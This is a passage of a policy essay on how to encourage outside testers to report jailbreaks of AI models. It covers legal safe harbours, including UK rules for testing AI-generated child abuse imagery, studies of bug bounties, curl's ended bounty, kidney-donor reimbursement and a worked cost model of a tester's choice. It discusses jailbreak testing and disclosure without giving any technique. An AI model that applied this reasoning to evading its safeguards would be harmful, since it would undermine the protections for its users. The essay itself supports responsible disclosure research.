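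Authorised testers would work under conditions set in the regulations or by the Secretary of State, who could suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to design safeguards that protect sensitive data, stop illegal images from leaking and look after researchers' wellbeing. The regulations may also make breaking a condition an offence punishable with a fine. They will need to specify whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence. This matters because a researcher who deletes a file a day late could bear a fine, though it would be harsh, but could lose their career if prosecuted for possessing the image.

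The power permits testing but does not require any developer to do it, so a company that would rather not know what its model can produce may never apply. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners thought the government needed to go further.

### Reporting without sending the evidence

Testers are usually advised to include the prompt and a copy of the model's output when they report a jailbreak. If the output is a child sexual abuse image, keeping or sending that copy may be another offence.

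Longpre and colleagues compared a selection of 12 prominent reporting systems and found that only one, the AI Incident Database, told reporters what to do with child sexual abuse material. The forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, although Google's bug bounty directs researchers to its separate channel for illegal content. A company may give advice elsewhere on its website, but a tester is most likely to need it while filling in the form.

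At the first stage of FLARE-AI, reporters indicate whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If it does, the system replaces the normal form with information on which authorities accept such reports. This is meant to keep anyone from sending an illegal image to several companies and databases at once, a danger that child-safety experts had warned the designers about.

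This makes a second offence less likely, but the tester may already have committed the first by making the image. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that difficult questions about researchers' liability remain.

### Whose permission counts

A private safe harbour works when the company holds the right it is waiving, such as the right to enforce its terms of service or to control access to its servers. The law on intimate images of adults also allows consent, but only from the person in the picture. A tester could ask an adult volunteer for permission to use their photograph, though the developer's terms might still forbid the test. Nobody can give that permission for a sexual image of a child. The law protects children in general as well as any child in the picture, so only a legislature can create a reliable exception.

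If the exception covers only named bodies, it leaves uninvited testers unprotected. That limit is easier to justify here than in ordinary security research, where Britain's plan to protect only accredited professionals looks too narrow. The images are harmful in themselves, and a hobbyist is unlikely to have secure storage or psychological support. A good-faith research defence open to anyone would also let offenders who use chatbots tell the police they were doing research.

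But under this restriction, developers would often be testing their own products and would still have incentives to overlook embarrassing results. Independent checks would depend on a few charities with limited staff. Ministers could reduce this problem by authorising some university researchers and requiring authorised bodies to accept suggestions from the public. Someone who suspected that a general jailbreak would also defeat an image model's child-safety filters could then report it for an authorised tester to check, without trying it themselves.

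Testers need separate protection if they come across an illegal image by accident, for example while checking whether a model produces violent pictures. Section 72 already provides a defence for a person who receives an image generator without asking for it and does not keep it for an unreasonable time. Parliament could adopt a similar rule for images that appear unexpectedly during other tests, provided the tester stops, reports the result and keeps no copy.

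If the hypothetical tester had spent the $1,200 on an image model and produced illegal images, reimbursing them would not reduce their criminal risk, and a funder who had knowingly agreed to pay for the attempt might also be at legal risk. Authorised testers in Britain may have to pay for their protection, because the Act lets the government charge them fees to recover the cost of running the scheme.

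## Google's 2024 reward increase: what more money changed

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. It had not substantially changed the programme's rewards since 2013, so the increase was a rare chance to see how outsiders respond to more money. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the flaws that outsiders reported before and after the increase. The most valuable reports had been very rare and became much more common. The evidence that the total number of reports rose is weaker.

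All the authors have ties to Google Research and worked from the company's private records, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The study covers ordinary software flaws, not jailbreaks.

### How the study compared before and after

The data cover 957 bugs that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. Wang and colleagues counted only bugs that Google's reviewers had classed as vulnerabilities. They excluded duplicates and bugs from special grants and in-person events, which often target top researchers.

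Google sets rewards by the kind of flaw and the system it affects. It sorts systems into tiers, with Tier 0 for those where a flaw could have global impact. The maximum reward is $101,010, for a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on Google's most sensitive servers. The maximum for a flaw that lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone using a top-tier application rose from $7,500 to $20,000, while rewards for the lowest tier did not change. Reviewers also grade how dangerous the attack is and mark exceptionally good reports as "high merit".

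Wang and colleagues compared the average number of bugs a month before and after the increase. Because the number might have risen anyway, they also looked at two Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. These programmes received 367 bugs from 199 people, and their monthly average rose by 11%, with no statistically significant change in any type of bug.

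The study also used a regression discontinuity, which fits one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts afterwards, then measures the gap between them at July. If nothing else changed that month, a sudden jump is evidence that the higher rewards caused it. The method can miss a slow effect, and a difficult bug may take months to find, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether the line became steeper after July.

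### More valuable bugs, and perhaps more bugs overall

The average rose from 35.4 to 48.3 bugs a month, an increase of about 13 (95% range 3.9 to 22.0), or 37%. The regression discontinuity estimate of the jump was also about 13, but its range of −2.5 to 28.6 includes zero, so there may have been no jump. The change in slope was not significant either.

The total also depends on how the study treats Google Cloud. In October 2024, Google moved Cloud bugs into a new programme with similarly high rewards, and the main analysis combines the two programmes. Without Cloud bugs, which had made up about 40% of the original programme's total, the overall number did not rise. Some of the difference may be due to publicity for the new programme and to a large grant in December that drew top bug hunters away from the original programme's ordinary work. The 37% increase is therefore a fair description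 of what happened, but it does not reliably show how much the higher rewards contributed.

The gains in valuable bugs are more convincing. Tier 0 bugs went from one every three months to more than three a month, and both the jump in July and the change in slope were statistically significant. High-merit bugs rose from 1.5 a month to 5.7. Their number did not jump significantly in July but grew significantly faster afterwards, as one would expect if good reports take time to prepare. Both gains remained when the study left out Cloud bugs. High-severity bugs also increased on average, but the effect was not significant in either regression test.

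Tier 0 bugs grew from about 1% of the total to 7%, while the share from Google's ordinary applications, Tier 2, fell by half. Bug hunters seem to have moved some of their effort to the targets where rewards had risen most. However, Google redrew the categories in its reward table at the same time, so reviewers might have started to classify some bugs differently.

### Elasticity, with one example worked through

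In economics, elasticity measures how strongly supply responds to price. Here it is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. An elasticity of 1 means the number of bugs grows in proportion to the reward. The number grows more slowly than the reward if elasticity is below 1, and faster if it is above 1.

The monthly average for Tier 0 bugs rose 900%, from 0.33 to 3.33. Google's average reward for a Tier 0 bug rose 124%, from $7,416.66 to $16,625.55. Dividing 900 by 124 gives an elasticity of a little over 7, which the paper reports as 7.24.

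The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 2.20 to 32.44. The monthly averages imply only about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it, so a few lucky finds could have changed the result a great deal. This is too little evidence to conclude that doubling the reward again would bring in eight times as many of these bugs.

The other elasticity estimates are lower. For high-merit bugs, the estimate is 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) in the current version of the paper and 2.16 in an earlier version. It is 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) for high-severity bugs and about 0.21 for all bugs together, which means that doubling the average payment was associated with roughly 20% more bugs overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that bug hunters were already finding most of the easy flaws but could shift effort to harder ones.

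Another problem is that these estimates use the average amount Google paid, which depends on the bugs reported as well as on the price list. The average payment rose by 76% even in the two programmes with unchanged rewards, so some of the measured "price increase" in the main programme may reflect more valuable bugs rather than higher listed rewards.

Based on the averages, Google's spending on these bugs rose from about $53,000 a month to about $202,000, which works out to roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. That is expensive if the aim is more reports, but a single serious flaw in a Google login system could cost far more. The value of the increase also depends on how many of the bugs Google's own engineers would have found, which the study does not determine.

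### Professional and incidental researchers

People who had taken part before July 2024 accounted for most of the growth in valuable bugs. The reward increase did not bring in more new people, but it did attract a few very productive ones, who contributed to the rise in both valuable bugs and total bugs.

To explain this, Wang and colleagues divide bug hunters into two types. Professional researchers treat the work as a major source of income, so a higher reward can persuade them to attempt a harder target or switch from another company's programme. Incidental researchers report flaws as a hobby, or because they come across one while using a product. The reward must be large enough to make reproducing and documenting the flaw worthwhile for them, but raising it further has little effect.

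This is the paper's interpretation of the pattern, since the researchers did not ask anyone about their motives. It is plausible, and it matters for reimbursement because, if many finders only need to be paid for the work of filing a report, a modest payment might be as effective as a large reward in persuading them to report. But the study did not test such a payment. The hypothetical tester from earlier sections does not fit either type well, because they have no income from testing but went looking for a flaw on purpose.

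Higher rewards may also draw bug hunters from other companies' programmes without increasing the total work they do. Wang and colleagues knew of no other large programme that raised its rewards during the study, so some of Google's productive newcomers may have stopped looking for bugs in other companies' software. That would help Google, but the public would gain less. An AI developer that doubled its reward for jailbreaks might similarly draw skilled testers away from a rival whose model needed more attention.

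*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of 35 public programmes on HackerOne, found a similar movement between programmes. In a typical programme, discoveries peaked soon after launch and then declined in proportion to time raised to the power of −0.4. On that curve, a programme receives about 40% as many bugs in its tenth week as in its first. Later bugs paid more on average, but not enough to make up for the greater difficulty of finding them, so bug hunters moved to newer programmes.

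Google's gains may also have faded. Total bug numbers kept rising until September 2025, when the follow-up data end, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year, possibly because the easier ones had run out. By then the unchanged programmes were also receiving more bugs, other companies had raised their rewards, and AI tools had spread, so it is hard to tell how much of the later growth came from Google's increase.

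In 2021, Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne data to build an economic model of bug bounties. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier studies of this kind could show little about causation because they had no sudden price change to analyze. They believe their study is the first to estimate separate elasticities by impact and severity.

### What bug hunters said they wanted

Surveys can show what matters to bug hunters besides money. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their participation, then had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors. They also interviewed 24 people. Of the 115 people in the larger survey who gave their yearly bounty income, 90 made less than $30,000.

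The study turned the ratings into a score for each factor. The predicted chance that a bug hunter rates one factor above another is the first score divided by the sum of the two. Among the benefits of bug hunting, money scored 0.191, learning 0.170 and legal safe harbour 0.118, so a bug hunter would rate money above learning only 53% of the time and above legal safe harbour 62% of the time. Reputation and gifts such as T-shirts came near the bottom.

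Money mattered, but not overwhelmingly. Eight interviewees said other motives mattered more, and one looked for programmes that paid nothing because bugs in them were easier to find. When participants chose between programmes, the range of systems they could test mattered most.

Their main complaint was slow or missing replies, followed by disappointing reward decisions. Fear of legal threats ranked 15th of 16 challenges. That seems to conflict with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2016 survey, in which most researchers said such threats might discourage them from working with a vendor.

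The difference may come from who answered each survey. Akgul and colleagues mostly recruited people active in bug bounties, where companies invite testing and often promise not to sue. People who had avoided testing altogether because of legal risk were unlikely to take part. The participants also ranked a safe harbour fifth of 15 factors when choosing a programme, so they may have worried little about lawsuits because they had picked programmes that protected them. An AI tester who works without permission is probably closer to the people who told the government agency they were worried. Both surveys are fairly old, and neither asked about jailbreaks.

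### What happened when curl stopped paying

Curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices, did the opposite of Google and ended its bug bounty. The programme opened in April 2019 and closed at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. A little over a year before it closed, he had called the bounty an "absolute and undisputed success".

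By then, false reports had overwhelmed the seven-person security team. Many were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", long and convincing descriptions of flaws that did not exist. Each report typically took three or four people at least half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours. LWN reports that Stenberg tried asking people to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He also tried banning them, but they could open new accounts.

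| Period | Reward | Security reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Roughly $500 to $5,000 | 477 in total | 73, or about 15% |
| 2025 | Still offered | About two a week by July | About 5% or less |
| Spring 2026 | None | More than one a day by May | 15–16% |

Stenberg suspected that the prospect of money caused much of the flood. Money cannot be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid for bug reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful increase over the same period.

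Reports soon picked up again after curl ended its rewards. By May 2026, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure*, they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The project was so overloaded that it refused all vulnerability reports in July, as he announced in *curl summer of bliss*. But the reports had become much better. Curl confirmed around 15% of them as real vulnerabilities in spring 2026, compared with about 5% at most in 2025.

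AI tools were getting better at finding real flaws during the same months, so this improvement shouldn't be credited to the end of the bounty. Stenberg says almost every report now involves AI tools, and more than 20 other open-source projects told him they had seen the same trend. Curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when the bounty closed, then moved back in March. Reports "dried out substantially" in between, and Stenberg was unsure whether the lack of payment or the new website was the cause.

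Still, curl shows that a well-known project can receive many valid reports without offering a reward. Some finders have other reasons to look for flaws, including a salary. Stenberg describes how an Anthropic employee using the company's new scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in years in September 2026. An unknown project, or one whose flaws interest no employer, might not receive as many valid reports without a bounty.

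curl is now short of people to check and fix bugs. Its 14 October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. The project moved to earlier disclosure because of the number of reports, not the lack of payment.

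The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards, reached a similar conclusion. It had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. It paused new submissions in spring 2026 because AI-assisted research had upset that balance by expanding discovery, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The Node.js project then had to pause its own bounty because it lost this funding, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Large AI developers can afford more reviewers than curl, but a scheme that pays for jailbreak reports would also need a budget for reviewing them.

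### How far the results apply to jailbreaks

A software bug usually disappears once someone fixes it, which limits how many a larger reward can uncover. Jailbreaks may be almost unlimited, as Google has argued. A larger reward might therefore increase jailbreak reports more than bug reports, but many could be small variations on a known technique. The high elasticity for Tier 0 bugs also depended on skilled people being able to move to harder targets. A reward for universal jailbreaks might have a similar effect, since these take more work than narrower ones, but nobody has published a comparable study of them.

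Google also raised what testers earn when they find a bug, whereas reimbursement reduces what they lose when they don't. A professional who expects to find several bugs a year can absorb the cost of some searches that find nothing, so a bigger reward may be enough to motivate them. Someone with little money may care more about not losing $1,200. An elasticity calculated from rewards cannot predict how that person would respond to having their costs repaid.

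The study's largest gap is that it doesn't show what people do after finding a flaw, because Google's records contain only the bugs reported to it. The people behind the extra reports after July 2024 might otherwise have published the flaw, sold it, kept quiet or never looked for it. The money paid for a new discovery only if the person would never have looked. In the other cases, it changed what happened to a flaw that would have been found anyway. The data cannot separate these possibilities or show whether higher rewards make people more willing to accept secrecy terms like those in the biological jailbreak programmes.

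Wang and colleagues deliberately ended their main analysis in December 2024, before AI tools for finding bugs became widespread. Those tools could change a tester's costs as well as the number of reports. If they cut the hypothetical tester's 60 hours to 20 but left the usage fees at $1,200, a scheme that repaid only fees would cover three-quarters of the tester's total cost instead of half, with time valued at $20 an hour.

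## Repaying costs without a reward: kidney donors, research credits and the tester's choice

No published study appears to have tested whether repaying AI testers' costs makes them more likely to report a jailbreak. The closest research on testers is about rewards, such as Wang and colleagues' work on Google's 2024 reward increase. The best evidence on repaying costs alone comes from kidney donation, because US law forbids paying people for a kidney but lets others cover the donor's expenses.

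### Repaying kidney donors' travel costs

People who offer a kidney have to travel to a transplant centre for tests, the operation and check-ups, often with a companion. Most pay at least part of the travel costs themselves. In January 2008 the National Living Donor Assistance Center (NLDAC), a federally funded programme, began repaying donors on low incomes. *Subsidizing Altruism in Living Organ Donation* (Schnier, Merion and colleagues, 2018) reports that the programme covered travel and incidental expenses up to $6,000 and paid approved donors $2,800 on average. At that time the programme did not cover lost wages.

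The study followed 239 transplant centres from 2003 to 2012. Donors apply to NLDAC through their centre, and some centres started applying later than others or never did. The researchers could therefore use a difference-in-difference model to compare the change in transplants at participating centres with the change at the rest over the same months. They adjusted for lasting differences between centres, national trends, the length of waiting lists and the patients' health and background. Participating centres carried out about 14% more living-donor transplants than the model predicted they would have without the programme.

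Some of that difference may not be due to the money. A centre applies when it has a donor who needs help, so a centre that happens to attract more donors is also more likely to apply. Participating centres also did more living-donor transplants before the programme, 2.8 a month compared with 0.8 at the others. The result held in several versions of the model, but Schnier and colleagues make no claim about what would happen if a centre outside the programme started applying.

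The estimate also looks high next to the number of people NLDAC helped. American surgeons carried out 5,619 living-donor kidney transplants in 2012, about 95% of them at centres that had applied to NLDAC at some point. A 14% increase at those centres would mean roughly 650 extra transplants, but NLDAC helped only 426 donors that year. *Breaking Barriers and Bridging Gaps*, an article on kidney care for Black and Hispanic patients, reports that over 75% of the donors NLDAC helped said afterwards that they would not have donated without it. If three-quarters of the 426 would not have donated otherwise, the programme added about 320 transplants, or 6%. That is still a substantial effect for a programme that spent $1.8 million in fiscal year 2013.

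Randomised trials could settle the question, but none has yet done so. One would have compared an offer to repay lost wages with no offer, but its sponsor ended it early, according to MedPath's *Effect of Lost Wage Reimbursement to Kidney Donors on Living Donation Rates*. Veeva's *Living Kidney Donor Lost Wages Trial* lists a second trial as complete, with 453 participants, but no results seem to have appeared. That trial compared repayment of up to $1,500 with up to $3,000, according to Rodrigue, Pavlakis and colleagues (2017) in *The Living Donor Lost Wages Trial*, so it could show whether a higher limit helps, but not whether repayment works better than nothing.

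In *Strategic innovations to reduce disincentives and increase living kidney donation*, Leonberg Yoo (2025) compared donation before and after 103 centres joined programmes run by the National Kidney Registry, and concluded that the programmes can increase donation. The data came from the registry itself. The programmes also simplified the donation process, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of repaying costs.

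Some American states offer donors tax relief or paid leave, but Schnier and colleagues cite several studies that found no resulting increase in living organ donation. One of those studies did find an increase in bone marrow donation, and suggested that the benefit was large enough to make up for a fairly minor procedure but too small for major surgery. Something similar may apply to testers. A few hundred dollars could easily make up for an evening spent writing a report, but it would do little for someone who fears a lawsuit.

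Congress also allowed the donor programme to cover the costs of people who travel to a centre for evaluation, even if doctors then turn them down. Of 3,918 applications up to the 2013 fiscal year, NLDAC approved 1,133 from people who turned out to be ineligible to donate. A tester who looks for a jailbreak and finds none is in much the same position.

### Rewards, duties and protections for people who report wrongdoing

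Kidney donors break no rules by helping. Whistleblowers are closer to testers in one respect, because they risk retaliation from the organisation they report on. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) used experimental surveys of a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to compare four ways a law can encourage people to report illegal conduct: paying them, protecting them, giving them a duty to report, and making them liable if they stay silent. In some cases, offering money led to less reporting.

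The results are useful mainly as a warning against assuming that any payment helps. Survey participants do not risk their jobs, and they may misjudge how they would act if they did. Feldman and Lobel also discuss a "holier-than-thou effect", people's tendency to think they are more moral than others. Someone who likes to think money would not influence them may say so in a survey and still take the money.

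Results from laboratory experiments, in which participants can gain or lose real money, have been more favorable to rewards. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that reporting increased with rewards, fines for people who knew of misconduct and kept quiet, and even simple commands. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, also found that financial rewards made reporting more likely, without substantially weakening people's other motives.

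Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, ran a field experiment with 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education and found that paying people to report their colleagues can backfire if they consider it immoral to be paid for harming someone. This seems less likely with jailbreak reports, which describe a flaw in a product and usually benefit the company that receives them.

The finding about simple commands may matter more to AI developers, because they could act on it at almost no cost. Developers cannot impose a legal duty on strangers, but they can write "if you find a jailbreak, send it here" where users will see it, which most do not do.

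### Whether payment weakens the wish to help

In 1970, the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors might reduce the supply of blood. Economists call it crowding out when money discourages generosity. People who give blood for free can feel generous and look generous to others, but a small payment may make giving blood look like a badly paid job.

In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson tested the idea with 262 students in Gothenburg who were not already donors. They invited each student to take the health examination that Swedish donors must pass before giving blood. One randomly chosen group was offered no payment, another was offered 50 kronor (then about $7), and a third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. The researchers provided a bus to and from the hospital for everyone who agreed, so the payment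 was a small reward and covered no travel costs.

| Offer | All students who agreed | Women who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 43% | 52% |
| 50 kronor | 33% | 30% |
| 50 kronor, to keep or give to charity | 44% | 53% |

The fall from 43% to 33% was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that payment discouraged students in general. The fall among women was significant at the 5% level in a simple comparison, but only at the 10% level after adjusting for the students' faculty. About a third of the men agreed whatever the offer. Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare men and women and had too few participants to do it reliably, so the result for women could easily be due to chance.

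Later field trials mostly found the opposite. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, in *Rewarding Altruism*, studied nearly 100,000 people and found that rewards increased blood donation, and more valuable rewards increased it more. Some people moved their donation to a blood drive that offered a reward, and donations dipped shortly after the offer ended, but rewards still increased donations overall. Goette and Stutzer, in *Blood Donations and Incentives*, ran a three-month experiment with more than 10,000 previous donors. Lottery tickets increased donations, especially among less motivated donors, and donations did not drop afterwards.

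A 2013 review by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found that 18 of 19 incentives had increased blood donations, according to Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?*. The exception was a free cholesterol test. The researchers found no effect on blood safety in the 15 incentives for which they had data. Macis explains that the earlier, more pessimistic evidence came largely from uncontrolled studies, surveys and hypothetical questions in laboratories. That is a good reason to trust the field trials more, although the students in Mellström and Johannesson's study faced a real decision rather than a hypothetical one.

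Reimbursing testers should be less likely than rewarding them to crowd out their motivation to help. Schnier and colleagues make this argument about kidney donors, who end up no richer than if they had not donated and can still see their donation as a gift. No one has tested this on people who report jailbreaks. A cautious funder could copy the Swedish charity option and let testers give the money to charity. Of the 39 students who accepted that offer, 29 chose to give the money away.

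### Research credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

The closest thing to reimbursement in AI testing is free API credit for researchers. A company gives researchers the credits before they start, instead of repaying their costs afterwards, and they can spend the credits only on that company's models.

OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after 12 months, and reviews applications every three months. It wants researchers to study topics including misuse and red teaming. Applicants need a current affiliation with a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. This excludes the hypothetical tester if they work alone. Recipients must still follow the usage policy. If OpenAI suspends someone for their research, the only remedy it mentions is an appeal.

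OpenAI asks applicants to read its *Sharing & publication policy*. In it, the company welcomes research about its API and asks researchers to report safety or security issues to it immediately. OpenAI words this as a request and sets no waiting period before publication. But it says it may take "appropriate actions to protect our users" if a publication concerns security or misuse. It does not specify these actions, so a researcher who wants to publish a jailbreak cannot tell whether they include closing the researcher's account.

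Anthropic gives fewer instructions with its credits. According to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, successful applicants in AI safety and alignment receive $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases. The company reviews applications once a month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and does not explain refusals. The page mentions no duty to report findings and no limit on publishing them.

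However, these researchers must still follow Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic takes action against any account with too many suspicious prompts. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption for them. Anthropic directs everyone else who studies jailbreaks to its bug bounty, which requires an NDA. An outsider without contacts therefore has to choose between using the credits, where they are free to publish but may lose their account, and joining the bug bounty, where they have permission to test but must keep their work secret.

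A $1,000 grant would have covered most of the hypothetical tester's $1,200 in usage fees, so the amounts are realistic for a small project. They are modest compared with what the same companies give scientists. Anthropic's science programme offered up to $20,000 in credits, according to UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). In July 2026, OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free access through 2027 to its most advanced models for research in science and mathematics, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Some of the difference may reflect how much computing the projects need, but the science programmes show that the companies could afford larger grants for safety testing.

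### The tester's choice as a sum

The hypothetical tester has now spent the $1,200 and found a universal jailbreak. They can stay silent, report it or publish it. The figures that follow are invented dollar values for each choice, covering everything the tester cares about, with silence set at $0.

Reporting the jailbreak would give the tester satisfaction worth $500. Writing it up would take time worth $300. There is also a legal risk, whose expected cost is the chance of trouble multiplied by the size of the loss. If there is a 5% chance of losing $20,000 in lawyers' fees, closed accounts and missed work, the expected loss is $1,000. The value of reporting is therefore:

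500 − 300 − 1,000 = −800

Publishing would bring public credit worth $1,100 and take $200 worth of time. It would also annoy the developers more, so the chance of trouble rises to 6% and the expected loss to $1,200:

1,100 − 200 − 1,200 = −300

Both results are below 0, so the tester stays silent, even though they would like the flaw fixed. The next table shows how different kinds of help would change the choice.

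| Help offered | Value of reporting | Value of publishing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −800 | −300 | Stay silent |
| $1,200 in credits before testing, with no conditions | −800 | −300 | Stay silent |
| $1,200 repaid if the tester reports | +400 | −300 | Report |
| No legal risk from reporting | +200 | −300 | Report |
| No legal risk from reporting or publishing | +200 | +900 | Publish |

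Removing the legal risk of reporting is enough to get the report, without paying the tester anything. Repaying the $1,200 also works, but the tester still faces the same 5% chance of losing $20,000, so the funder is in effect paying them to take that risk. A developer that controls the risk could avoid this payment by promising not to sue the tester or suspend their account, provided the tester believed the promise.

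The result depends on the figures. If the tester expected only an automated reply and got no satisfaction from reporting, reporting would be worth −$100 to them even with repayment, and they would stay silent. Crowding out could also keep them silent despite a $1,200 repayment, but only if it destroyed more than $400 of the $500 satisfaction. A token payment is riskier. If a $50 voucher made the tester feel less generous and cut their satisfaction by $100, reporting would be less attractive than with no payment.

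The amount a tester spent is also a poor guide to how much money would persuade them to report. This tester needs just over $800. If they had found the jailbreak after spending $600, full repayment would fall about $200 short. If they had spent $2,400, it would pay them far more than they needed. A flat payment of $900 for each valid report would be enough in both of these cases and in the original one, but if the tester had spent only $600, the other $300 would be a reward.

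### Money before the search and money after it

By the time the tester chooses, the $1,200 is spent whatever they do. It is a sunk cost, so it doesn't count when comparing reporting with publishing. Credits given in advance without conditions therefore leave the choice unchanged. They might even make the tester more nervous about reporting, because applying for them gives the developer the tester's name and employer.

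Credits given in advance mostly affect whether a tester searches at all, while repayment tied to a report mostly affects what the tester does with a finding. Suppose a search costs $1,200 in fees and one search in four finds a jailbreak. If testers are repaid only after reporting a jailbreak, they get back an average of $300 per search, which is little help to someone who cannot afford to lose $1,200. Credits cover the fees whether or not the search succeeds.

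A funder who wants both could pay most of the fees at the start and hold back the rest until the tester submits a report, even a short one describing a search that found nothing. This would support people whose attempts fail, as the kidney programme does, and produce a record of what testers had already tried, which bug bounties rarely collect. Based on the figures above, though, the amount held back would have to exceed $800 unless the developer also reduced the legal risk.

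If a promise protects publication without conditions, as in the last row of the table, the tester gains most by publishing at once, before either developer can fix its model. A better promise would protect only testers who follow coordinated disclosure. Publishing at once would still be worth −300 to the tester, while reporting and then publishing would be worth 200 + 900 = 1,100, if the delay did not reduce the public credit.

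Suppose a developer offers that tester $1,200 on condition that they never publish. Reporting in secret would then be worth 200 + 1,200 = 1,400, more than the 1,100 from reporting and then publishing, so the tester would take the money. The developer would still get its report, but users and other companies would lose the warning. Without the condition, the same $1,200 would make reporting and then publishing worth 2,300.

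A secrecy condition does much less harm when the tester would have stayed silent anyway, because the public would not have heard about the flaw from that person and at least one developer can now fix it. The condition therefore harms the public more as legal protection improves, since more testers would otherwise publish. A developer that adopts a good safe harbour but keeps a permanent NDA on its payments may be undoing much of the safe harbour's benefit.

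### Padded claims, poor reports and dependence on the developer

Anyone who repays expenses risks paying inflated claims. Usage fees are fairly easy to check, since the developer records every request and the tester can send the bill to an independent funder. It is harder to tell whether the requests were necessary. A tester who expects full repayment has little reason to economise and could run thousands of pointless prompts or use the account for paid work.

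The kidney programmes deal with this partly through limits. NLDAC still pays no more than $6,000 per donor, gives donors a restricted payment card for travel, and repays wages only for set periods, such as up to four weeks of recovery. Generous cover also does not necessarily lead to many claims. *Wages, Travel, and Lodging Reimbursement by the National Kidney Registry* examined Donor Shield, which covers donors automatically and has no income limit. Of the 1,260 donors it covered between January 2019 and February 2020, only 326 (26%) used it. This is only moderately reassuring for AI testing, because anyone can send prompts to a chatbot in order to claim expenses, whereas people would not donate a kidney for that reason.

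A developer can avoid most of the problem by providing access instead of money. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic used to give API credits to participants in its bug bounty but replaced them with free model access, partly to prevent misuse of its platform. Testers with free access have no bill to inflate, but only the developer can offer such access.

Poor reports may be a bigger problem than padded bills. Curl's bug bounty showed how quickly false reports can overwhelm a small team. Reimbursement should attract fewer of them than a reward, because a person who uses AI to write 20 worthless reports makes no profit if the funder repays only documented fees. But someone who wants free use of an expensive model could still submit a weak report to get the bill paid.

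Legal protection can also attract bad reports. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, ran a laboratory experiment in which protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misconduct but also more meritless claims. The participants who played prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened the protection's deterrent effect. A developer that receives hundreds of bad jailbreak reports might likewise stop reading them carefully.

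Repaying costs only after a reviewer has reproduced the jailbreak would improve the reports, but a tester who found nothing would again bear the whole cost, much as in a bug bounty. A funder could instead ask for evidence of a serious attempt, such as a plan agreed beforehand and a log of what the tester tried. Clear instructions also help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the quality of submissions improved after Anthropic gave participants test questions and grading rubrics.

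Testers' dependence on the developer is harder to fix. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies' research-access programmes had too little funding and could favour researchers who shared the company's values. A tester who needs another $1,000 next year has a reason to choose a topic the company likes and to describe its failures gently. This can happen without any threat from the company, particularly if it never explains why it rejects applicants.

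A shared fund like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for rewards would weaken this pressure if it also repaid costs and if people outside the companies chose which testers to repay. But it could not waive a developer's terms of service or reopen a suspended account. The hypothetical tester would get the $1,200 back but still face the same expected legal loss of $1,000 for reporting, unless the developers agreed to remove it.
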